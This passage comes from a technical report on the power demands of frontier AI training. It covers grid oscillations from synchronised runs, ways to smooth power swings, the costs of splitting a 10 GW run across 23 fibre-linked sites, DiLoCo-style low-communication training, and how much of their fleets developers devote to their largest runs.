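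Oscillations can spread from a fairly small source. In January 2019, a faulty gas-fired unit in Florida whose output varied by about 200 MW set off oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected it. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a gigawatt-scale training run could produce much larger swings. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that NERC has already seen significant oscillations from large loads and that these were one reason for the May alert.

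Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that serving users (inference) does not create such fluctuations, presumably because requests arrive at different times. A campus that trains one model with all its chips is therefore harder for a utility to supply than one of the same size that divides its chips among many uses.

### Ways to smooth the swings

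Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Chips run dummy calculations during pauses | Training slows by less than 5%; energy wasted | A fault in the dummy job can crash the training job |
| Smoothing built into GB200 chips | Each chip limits how fast its power changes and keeps it above a set floor | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% | The floor can't go above 90% of rated power |
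| Energy storage in each rack | Storage charges during pauses and discharges during calculation | Extra equipment, but little wasted energy | Covering the start and end of a run would take too much storage |

They recommend combining storage with one of the other methods, plus a monitoring system that reduces power if dangerous frequencies appear.

With the built-in method's floor at 90% of rated power, a chip's power can still vary by 20% of the rating, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating by 10%. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, a limit the chips alone could not meet.

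The remaining variation also grows with the campus. GB200 chips account for about 41% of a site's rated power, so the power draw of a 1 GW campus running one job could still swing by about 80 MW. At 5 GW the swing would be about 410 MW, twice that at the source of the Florida oscillations. These are upper estimates, because the racks' power supplies normally absorb the brief peaks above the rating.

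The built-in feature's lifespan is also uncertain. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and describes software that Oracle uses instead. Oracle has an interest in promoting its own method, but has also run it on real training jobs.

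Large on-site batteries can also help, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type can offset only 40 to 60% of the swings, depending on the grid. Constant charging also wears batteries out. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. This doesn't help with a single run whose chips must all pause together.

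### Connecting sooner by using less power at peaks

The most optimistic estimate of available power assumes that data centers can cut their use when electricity demand is highest. A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, found that the existing US grid could serve 76 GW of new data centers if they gave up about 22 hours of computing a year at those times.

Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day training run, they would lengthen it by less than 1%. If the agreement let a campus connect a year earlier, the developer would gain nearly 400 hours of use that year for every hour it gave up.

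Evidence that AI data centers can cut their power use when the grid is strained is still limited. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* reports that software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours. The cluster would have drawn less than a megawatt, and the software could pause or slow some jobs while others continued. When all the chips work on one synchronised training run, slowing some delays the rest, so the developer would have to slow or pause the whole run. The developer would also have to do this gradually, because a sudden cut would itself disturb the grid.

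The 76 GW is also a national total, so it doesn't show that 5 GW is available at any one site. Flexibility helps where power is short for a few hours a year, but not where the local lines are too small all year round.

### Which limits are physical

A grid is physically limited by the capacity of its lines, how quickly its generators can respond and the largest sudden change it can survive. New lines, batteries and better ride-through can raise these limits. The other obstacles, including turbine deliveries, pipelines, permits and landowners' consent, take time and money to overcome.

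Even the pessimists mostly describe delay rather than impossibility. In 2024, John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said that some sites could easily take 1 GW, but that 5 GW would "take some work" and 10 GW would take even more. Bye expected the US to have between a handful and a few dozen possible 1 GW sites by 2030, and at most three possible 5 GW sites.

Bye's forecast for 1 GW sites now looks likely to be correct, since two are already operating and five more are due by the end of 2028. The forecast for 5 GW sites is still uncertain. If PORTS-Pike in Ohio grows steadily from its planned 0.8 GW in 2028 to 8 GW in 2032, and its gas plants are ready on time, it would have 4.4 GW at the end of 2030.

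## Splitting one synchronised training run across distant sites

Few places can supply several gigawatts, but a developer could split a run across many sites that can each supply a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW cluster of this kind, with a data center next to each of the 23 eastern US gas plants described in the previous section. Epoch estimates that the split would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days and raise data center construction costs by less than 1%. The time estimate depends mainly on how much data the model can usefully process in one training step.

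### How the sites share the work

The sites would divide the work the way chips in one cluster usually do, with data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and every training step has four stages:

1. Software divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, so a 600 MW site gets twice as many tokens as a 300 MW site.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient, which holds one small adjustment for each of the model's parameters.
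3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them into a weighted average.
4. Every site applies the same averaged adjustments to its copy, so all the copies are identical again when the next step starts.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. *HALoS* (2025), a paper on training over slow networks, describes this fully synchronous method as the standard for pretraining language models. However, all sites have to wait for the slowest one at every step. Other methods let the sites synchronise less often, but they change how the model learns.

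At this scale, each site would have more than enough memory to store the whole model. Epoch's model of 72 trillion parameters would take up about 1,150 terabytes (TB), assuming 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the data needed to update them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts the memory of a 72-GPU rack at over 14 TB. One copy would therefore need about 80 racks, and the smallest of the 23 sites would have around 1,500.

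Within a site, developers also split the model. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's calculation among several chips, which have to combine their results at every layer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, recommends keeping this traffic inside one server. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips, and each group passes its output to the next.

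Tensor parallelism would be very slow between distant sites. Neighbouring sites on Epoch's network are 209 km apart on average, so a message takes about 1 millisecond (ms), compared with tens of microseconds inside the data center where Meta trained Llama 3. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 exchanges to process one piece of a batch, one per layer in the forward pass and one per layer in the backward pass. The chips would therefore wait at least 0.2 seconds for each piece, while data parallelism needs only one exchange between sites per step.

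Pipeline parallelism tolerates distance better. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested it on 64 chips across three data centers. But the method needs constant traffic between sites, and *PowerScale* (2026) describes it as inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks. Each site would also hold only some of the layers, so losing one site would stop the run. With data parallelism, the developer can adjust each site's share of the batch to the power available there.

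### How long each exchange takes

Epoch's network is a ring of optical fibre 4,800 km long. At the critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the cluster needs 4.75 seconds to compute one step. Epoch allows 250 ms for the exchange that follows, about 5% of the computing time. The exchange has two main delays:

- **Travel time.** Light takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, so a trip around the ring takes 24 ms. The switches at the 23 sites add 28 microseconds each, or 0.6 ms in total.
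- **Transmission time.** A gradient with 72 trillion values of 16 bits each contains 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second needs 192 ms to send it.

The total is about 217 ms, or 4.6% of the computing time. This would add 4.6 days to a 100-day run if the chips did no useful work during the exchanges.

The sites can combine their gradients in a single trip because they work on many pieces of the gradient at once. Each site adds its own values to a piece and passes the sum on. Partial sums travel around the ring in both directions until they meet, and the finished sum travels back out to every site. Each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, however many sites there are, so adding sites lengthens the travel time but hardly changes the transmission time.

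Transmission takes so long partly because the gradient covers all 72 trillion parameters, even though each token uses only 4 trillion of them. A model with 4 trillion parameters that used them all for every token would need the same computation per token, but its gradient would take only 11 ms to send.

*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls synchronous training over a wide-area network infeasible. This is clearly right for a frontier model on ordinary internet connections, since a single exchange of Epoch's gradient would take 32 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Epoch's design avoids this delay by using dedicated fibre links, each of which would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

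Developers are already building links of that capacity over shorter distances. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of data center regions. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) says the company's first links between AI sites are short enough to work without amplifiers along the route, which become necessary beyond 150 km. Most links on Epoch's ring would probably need them.

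The servers could handle the traffic. The racks at the smallest site have a combined external network capacity of 44 petabits per second, and the links to the two neighbouring sites would use 12 petabits per second of it.

### What the network costs

Epoch estimates the cost of the network at $410 million. Its published assumptions give nearly the same total:

| Item | Quantity | Unit cost | Total |
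|---|---|---|---|
| Laying fibre underground | 4,800 km | $53,300 per km | $256 million |
| Fibre, about 117 pairs | 4,800 km | $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches | 236 at each of 23 sites | $21,600 each | $117 million |
| Total | | | $405 million |

The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and their racks another $150 billion. The network would add less than 0.5% to the construction cost and less than 0.2% to the total.

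Epoch's estimate is probably too low, because its listed assumptions don't include the optical transceivers that plug into the switches and send the light. With 64 channels on each fibre pair, the ring needs about 345,000 of them. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, they would cost $3.4 billion, eight times Epoch's figure for the whole network.

Epoch leaves amplifiers out of its total too, but estimates that they would add only $2.4 to $4.8 million. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the usual spacing between amplifiers at 60 to 100 km, so the ring would need 48 to 80 amplifier stations. Epoch's estimate is therefore $30,000 to $100,000 per station, which seems very low for a station that serves 117 fibre pairs. But even at an assumed $5 million each, 80 stations would add only $400 million.

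Even with these corrections, the network is cheap compared with the data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. Spending that much on this ring would add about 4% to the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

*GeoPipe* nevertheless calls dedicated high-capacity links between data centers impractical because they are expensive and used inefficiently. The links in Epoch's design would be idle about 96% of the time if the sites used them only between computing steps. This is a serious objection for a company renting a few dozen chips, but a much weaker one for a company that has already spent $150 billion on racks.

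### A batch ten times smaller

Epoch takes its batch size from a formula by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*. If D is the number of training tokens, the formula gives

critical batch size in tokens = 2,048 × 0.0471 × D^0.462

For 2,000 trillion tokens, the result is 1.1 billion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters, on at most 549 billion tokens. Epoch therefore extends the trend to about 3,600 times the most data used for any of those models. A similar formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted independently in 2024 gives 1.8 billion tokens after conversion to the same definition. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies were far smaller in scale than this run.

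The batches developers are known to have used are much smaller. DeepSeek-V3's largest was 63 million tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run that gradually increased its batch to 25 million tokens, about half the critical size the formula gives for the run's 2 trillion training tokens.

Newer training algorithms may allow larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) compared AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights, with two newer ones. The newer algorithms remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. A batch of 110 million tokens, a tenth of Epoch's assumption, is therefore close to the largest that published experiments support.

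The table shows how the smaller batch and other changes affect the slowdown, assuming the chips do no useful work while the sites exchange gradients.

| Case | Computing time per step | Exchange time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's design | 4.75 s | 217 ms | 4.6% |
| 32-bit gradients | 4.75 s | 409 ms | 8.6% |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.75 s | 1,177 ms | 25% |
| Batch of 110 million tokens | 0.475 s | 217 ms | 46% |
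| The same batch with 32-bit gradients | 0.475 s | 409 ms | 86% |
| The same batch with links of 60 petabits per second | 0.475 s | 44 ms | 9% |

With a batch of 110 million tokens, the computing time per step falls by 90% but the exchange time doesn't change, so the run would need 146 days instead of 105. Faster links would help, but they could not meet Epoch's target without a shorter ring, because the travel time alone is about 5% of the shorter step.

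The number format of the gradients matters less. Epoch assumes 16 bits per value, while Patel and colleagues used 32 bits in their 2024 calculation for a similar exchange. They also expected a bandwidth of only about 1 petabit per second between regions, which would slow training by 25% even with Epoch's large batch.

The slowdown could be smaller if the sites sent gradients while still computing. Gradients are calculated from the last layer of the model to the first, so a site can send those for the last layers while it works on the earlier ones. This backward pass takes about two thirds of the computing time, or 320 ms of the shorter step, so most of a 217 ms exchange could in principle fit into it. But if a site processes its share of the batch in several pieces, the final gradients only become available during the last piece, which leaves less time for overlap.

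A smaller batch also has an advantage that partly makes up for the slowdown. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the data needed to reach a given result is

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum data. At a tenth of that size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum, or 55% as much. The computing time falls from 100 days to 55, and the 46% slowdown raises it to about 80. On these assumptions, the split run would reach the same result sooner with the small batch than with the large one, which takes 105 days.

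A single 10 GW site could also use the smaller batch, and would finish in 55 days if its chips stayed at 30% utilisation. That utilisation is doubtful, because a batch of 110 million tokens is only 30 tokens for each of the 3.7 million GPUs. If the single site did sustain it, splitting the run would add up to 25 days instead of five.

### Failures across 23 sites

If the loss of any site stopped the whole run, the run would be down more of the time than any single site. If each of the 23 sites worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 0.99^23, or 79%, of the time. At 99.9% per site, the figure would be 98%. Microsoft says that the grid can supply its Atlanta site 99.99% of the time, but faults in cooling, network or software can also stop a site.

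Data parallelism could avoid this because each remaining site still has the whole model, so the software could drop the failed site and divide the batch among the others. If it did so instantly and each site worked 99% of the time, the run would lose only 1% of its computing capacity on average. Today's training software often can't do this, and according to Patel and colleagues it usually has to restart the whole job from the last saved copy.

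Slow sites cause a similar problem. If one site runs 10% slower than planned, the computation in every step takes 10% longer until the software reduces that site's share of the batch.

The run could continue after a single cable cut. The cut would turn the ring into a chain, but the sites could still combine gradients in about the same time by passing running sums from both ends towards the middle. A second cut would leave some sites unable to reach the others.

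### Fibre routes and power for sale

Epoch acknowledges that getting permits for fibre across many states would be complex. Meta reports that connecting AI sites usually requires laying more fibre underground. It also expects amplifier stations on long routes to need their own planning permits and to be large because of the number of fibre pairs.

Some routes may already have unused fibre. Patel and colleagues write that fibre runs alongside most major roads, railways and power lines, and that companies usually lay more than they need. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says part of the company's AI network uses fibre that Microsoft bought years ago. However, Epoch's ring would fill about 80% of a standard 288-strand cable, and a developer may not find that much unused fibre on every route.

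The amount of new fibre is normal for the industry. IEEE ComSoc's *Fiber Optic Boost* estimates that each new AI data center needs about 135 miles (217 km) of new fibre routes just to reach the existing network. For 23 data centers, that comes to about 5,000 km, slightly more than the length of the ring.

Power supply is a weaker part of the design. The 23 plants have a combined spare capacity of 10.03 GW, which leaves no margin, and Epoch thinks these particular plants are unlikely to offer that much to data centers. It uses them as a sign that similar amounts of power should be available nearby. Every site would exceed 300 MW, so any grid connection requests would still face the wait of over 55 months. A developer could at least pursue all 23 requests at once, and one refusal would remove no more than 8% of the cluster.

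If each plant sold only half its spare capacity, the developer would need about 46 sites. If the ring were also twice as long, the exchange would take 241 ms, or 5.1% of the computing time with Epoch's batch. The network would cost about $800 million on Epoch's assumptions. A shortage of willing sellers would add sites, negotiations and permits, but would hardly slow the training.

### What happens to the power demand

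Splitting the run does not reduce its total power. The table compares one 10 GW site with the 23 sites in Epoch's design.

| | One site | 23 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility power | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Power needed to finish equally fast | 10 GW | up to 10.5 GW |
| Largest load at one site | 10 GW | 0.78 GW |
| Drop in the chips' power if the whole job stops | about 4 GW | about 4 GW |

The 10.5 GW includes power for enough extra chips to make up for the 4.6% slowdown. The network itself uses very little power by comparison. Meta says each transceiver adds 10 to 15 watts, so 345,000 of them would use at most about 5 MW, not counting switches and amplifiers.

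The largest single load falls by more than 90%. The two neighbouring sites near Chicago would together draw only 0.95 GW. A local fault that disconnected one site would remove less than 1 GW from the grid, far less than PJM lost in July 2026.

The power swings from synchronised training would remain after splitting the run, because all 23 sites would pause together. The sites are all on the same interconnected grid, which covers most of the eastern US and Canada. If the chips, which account for 41% of rated power, went almost idle during each exchange, total demand could drop by about 4 GW every five seconds. These 0.2 Hz swings would be slow enough to risk oscillations between distant regions of the grid. Each site's swing would be at most about 0.3 GW, which is easier for local equipment to absorb, but the developer would still need to smooth demand at all 23 sites.

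## Looser forms of multi-site training and what developers do in practice

Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs links of 6 petabits per second because its sites exchange a full gradient at every training step. Other methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, so they can use much slower links, but the resulting model may be slightly worse. Google and Meta have both split large pretraining runs between data centers, synchronising the sites at every step.

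### How DiLoCo works

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends up with weights θ_m.
3. The M sites average the changes in their weights: Δ = (1/M) × sum of (θ − θ_m).
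4. An "outer" update applies Δ to the shared weights, and the next cycle starts from the result.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the earlier updates.

Exchanging data once every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In the paper's main test, H was 500, and eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and training time. Spending that compute on eight times as many steps with smaller batches gave 14.72, but took eight times as long.

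### The loss in quality

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how the result depends on model size and the number of sites. The table shows how much higher the loss was with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, than with data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
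|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's results get worse with more sites and better with larger models. With two sites, it beat data parallelism on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run on 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a run on one. The synchronised design adds only 4.6% to the training time, so a developer that can afford the fibre would do better to synchronise every step. The penalty may be much smaller for very large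 models, since it shrinks with model size in every column of the table. A developer could also synchronise nearby sites fully and use DiLoCo only between two large groups.

In a newer version, sites don't have to wait for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, each site sends a different fragment of the model after every step and keeps training while a central program merges the fragments. The program can proceed without slow or offline sites. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way in eight groups on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for data parallelism. After further training, it did worse on a test of general knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) and better on mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). The paper also cites Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo produced worse models than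 data parallelism.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A full exchange of 16-bit gradients would take 38 to 96 seconds on such links, which explains why the paper's method was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In December 2025, Covenant AI was training a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, using a method related to DiLoCo.

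All of this is far below frontier scale. The 5-billion-parameter comparison took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per model, roughly 3,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP.

### What DiLoCo would change in a 10 GW run

Google's tests split the model into 24 fragments and sent one per step. For Epoch's model of 72 trillion parameters, each fragment would contain 48 terabits. Sending a fragment during the 4.75 seconds of computing would require a link of about 10 terabits per second instead of 6,000. One fibre pair carries 51 terabits per second, so the ring would need one pair instead of 117.

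Savings on fibre are small next to the $240 billion cost of the data centers. Tolerating chip failures could be worth more. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. When the chips are split into eight independent groups, the cluster's goodput, the share of its capacity spent on useful training, is 88%. Data parallelism reaches 58% if the software continues with fewer chips after a failure, as Google's already does. Google's announcement instead uses a figure of 27%, which is for software that stops whenever a chip fails.

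Sites that can join and leave a training run also suit a grid that has spare power only at certain hours. Google simulated a day-night cycle in which a run had four times its usual number of chips for half of the computation. DiLoCo finished in 62% of the normal time and data parallelism in 80%.

The sites would also no longer pause at the same moment. If the 23 sites paused independently, their power fluctuations would partly cancel, and the combined swing would typically be about a fifth of the synchronised 4 GW.

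### Why reinforcement learning spreads easily

In RL, the sites that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other. Each site only needs a recent copy of the weights. It sends its attempts and their scores to a training site, which uses them to update the model.

The returned text is much smaller than the weights. If one update uses 10,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, the text totals 16 gigabits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries in 0.16 seconds. Sending out new 8-bit weights for a 2-trillion-parameter model takes 160 seconds on the same link. In asynchronous RL, the sites continue with the old weights until the new ones arrive, and according to Epoch AI, the attempts often come from a model 2 to 5 updates out of date.

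Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this method for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. At the same ratio, the developer in the earlier example of a 7.5 GW RL stage would need 1.5 GW at the training site and could place the other 6 GW wherever it had power.

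Ease of spreading doesn't mean that developers will always spread RL. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, which was larger, in a centralised setting.

### Training over the public internet

Some groups use these methods to pool computers that belong to many owners. By the end of 2025, their largest pretraining runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI describes this as 1,000 times less than the largest frontier runs, such as Grok 4. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used about 170 times as much compute as the largest of these pooled runs.

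Covenant AI's Templar, the largest active network Epoch found, had about 1/300 of the useful computing speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Matching Templar's speed on Fairwater's hardware would take about 2 MW of IT power.

Bandwidth limits volunteers and small companies much more than large companies. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. Compressing the data and exchanging it less often can remove most of that delay, and Epoch considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but it doubts that these groups can gather enough chips. Their runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but at those rates they would need five and a half years to catch up.

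Internet-wide training is a poor guide to how a gigawatt run would work. A company that can buy a gigawatt of chips can also buy dedicated fibre and has no reason to accept slow links or unreliable machines.

### What developers have disclosed

| Run or test | Hardware | Locations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | Groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips | Several sites | About 97% goodput |
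| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips | Several data centers | 93% goodput |
| Meta, since Llama 4 | About 100,000 GPUs | Several nearby buildings | 11% of traffic between buildings |
| NVIDIA test (2025) | 3,072 GPUs | Two sites 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site throughput |

**Google.** *Gemini* (2023) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report that both Gemini runs used synchronous data parallelism between groups of chips. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that Gemini Ultra was trained "across multiple sites", but would not say how many. Goodput fell from 97% in the earlier run to 93% in the later one, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The drop can't be attributed to distance, because both runs used several data centers and the later run was larger. Hardware failures interrupted Gemini 2.5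 several times an hour, and the software took tens of seconds to continue without the failed chips.

Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5's chips were in two to four neighbouring buildings, and estimates that they needed 20 to 200 MW, most likely about 40 MW. One campus could have supplied that much power. The Gemini runs show that synchronised training across data centers works for frontier models, but they don't show that a power shortage forced Google to do it.

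*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes Meta's training runs on about 100,000 GPUs. About 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels only 17 km through fibre in that time, so the buildings were close together. For longer distances, Meta considers only "lossless" methods, which don't change how the model learns. It excludes others, such as DiLoCo, because they would complicate its researchers' work.

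Li and colleagues also found that the best way to split a run depends on the model. Data parallelism suits models that use all their parameters for every token, but pipeline parallelism between buildings can be faster for mixture-of-experts models, because their gradients are large compared with the computation per token. This finding is a reason for caution about Epoch's design, which uses data parallelism for a mixture-of-experts model.

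Of these results, only NVIDIA's isolates the effect of distance. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. To limit long-distance traffic, each site first combined its own gradients, and the sites then exchanged the totals in pieces while computing continued. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, close to the 24 milliseconds for a trip around Epoch's ring, so the test supports Epoch's view that delay over such distances is manageable. However, at 1.5 kW per GPU, the whole test needed less than 5 MW.

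Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network that connects its AI sites. If that counts each strand separately, as is usual in telecoms, it is about a sixth of the fibre in Epoch's ring. A Microsoft executive said in 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second, according to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. At that speed, exchanging 16-bit gradients at each step would take less than a tenth of a second for a model of 2 trillion parameters and almost three seconds for Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model.

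Microsoft's announcements describe the network's purpose but give no throughput for an actual run across both sites. Microsoft also says that training now includes fine-tuning, RL and generating synthetic data as well as pretraining, and that the network lets the company assign this work to different sites. "One job" across several sites could therefore mean several loosely connected jobs.

**Other developers.** *multicluster training* also reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. Google has since built a network for much larger runs. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites, which would take at least eight data centers of that size.

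### When developers will have to spread their runs

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they have no other option. A single site is simpler to manage, and future training methods might need more communication than distant sites can provide. For runs above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a network of sites of up to a few gigawatts each.

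Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, expects the change sooner. In *Microsoft Azure CTO*, Albergotti (2024) quotes him calling training across data centers "inevitable" because of limits on the power grid. At the time, he thought the sites would probably have to be close together. A year later, when Microsoft connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, it wrote that limits on land and power had already made it necessary to spread the work.

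Li and colleagues at Meta make the stronger claim that power demand and grid constraints prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of synchronised GPUs. This is no longer true in general, because OpenAI's Abilene campus has 824 MW of IT power, enough for about 400,000 GB200s. Microsoft's case for spreading training across sites is also weaker than it sounds, because its two Fairwater sites together have about 1.0 GW of IT power today, slightly less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone. Spreading may be necessary for a company with Microsoft's particular sites, but grid limits do not yet make it necessary for every developer.

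Whether the largest training run in 2030 will fit on one campus depends on how fast runs grow. It will fit if it needs 0.9 GW, as in the slower scenario above. If it needs 4 to 16 GW, as EPRI forecasts, it will need more power than any campus due by the end of 2028 can supply. The largest of these will have about 2.7 GW of facility power. Developers would then have to split runs at around 3 GW, well below Epoch's 10 GW, unless a project like PORTS-Pike opens on schedule.

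A pretraining run of 2 GW or more on one campus would support Epoch's view, and Anthropic has forecast such a run for 2027. Russinovich's view would gain support if a developer split a smaller pretraining run between distant regions because no single site had enough power. Spreading RL across sites would provide little evidence for either view, since it is easy to do even when power is plentiful.

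Grid measurements could provide evidence of whether two campuses synchronise at every training step, even if developers disclose nothing. Synchronised campuses would reduce their power at the same moments, every few seconds, while campuses that only exchange RL attempts and new weights would not. Batteries or software could hide this pattern.

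## How much of a developer's power its largest training run uses

There are two ways to measure how much of a developer's fleet a training run takes. The capacity share is the run's power divided by the power of the whole fleet while the run lasts. The yearly share is the run's portion of all the computing time the fleet provides in a year. If the fleet stays the same size,

yearly share = capacity share × run length in days ÷ 365

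A run that takes half the fleet for 30 days has a capacity share of 50% but a yearly share of 4%. Spreading the same run over 300 days would cut its capacity share to 5% and leave its yearly share at 4%. The capacity share determines how much power the run needs at once, but published data on spending give only the yearly share.

If a developer's fleet is growing, the yearly share also depends on when the training run takes place. In a fleet that triples during the year, a run that uses half the chips for a month takes up 2.4% of the year's capacity in January and 6.5% in December.

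### Developers' total power

OpenAI is the only leading developer known to have disclosed the total power of the data centers it uses. That total tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has made rougher estimates for OpenAI's rivals. Several are in H100-equivalents, which the table converts to power at 1.1 kW each, the ratio in OpenAI's fleet.

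| Developer | Power at the end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | An internal OpenAI memo |
| xAI | 0.7 to 0.8 GW | 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents |
| Google DeepMind | up to about 2.2 GW | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million operating H100-equivalents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1.3 GW | Half of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents Meta owned |

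These figures cover the capacity each developer uses, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes from the capacity the developer owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use. Google and Meta own most of their chips but use many of them for other work. The OpenAI figure presumably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which might add about 25%.

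Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, which would put either company's average for the year at about 3 GW. Anthropic's spending is consistent with that average. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.1 GW, so a gigawatt cost about $14 billion a year. At that price, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for 2.8 GW, or 2.2 GW if it paid 30% more because of this year's price rises.

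### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The most detailed public breakdown of a frontier developer's compute is Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. Total compute spending was therefore about $7 billion, of which $5 billion went to research and development (R&D).

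Epoch then estimated what OpenAI paid for the final training runs of the models it released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The window starts and ends a quarter late because developers train models some months before releasing them. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it to a cost.

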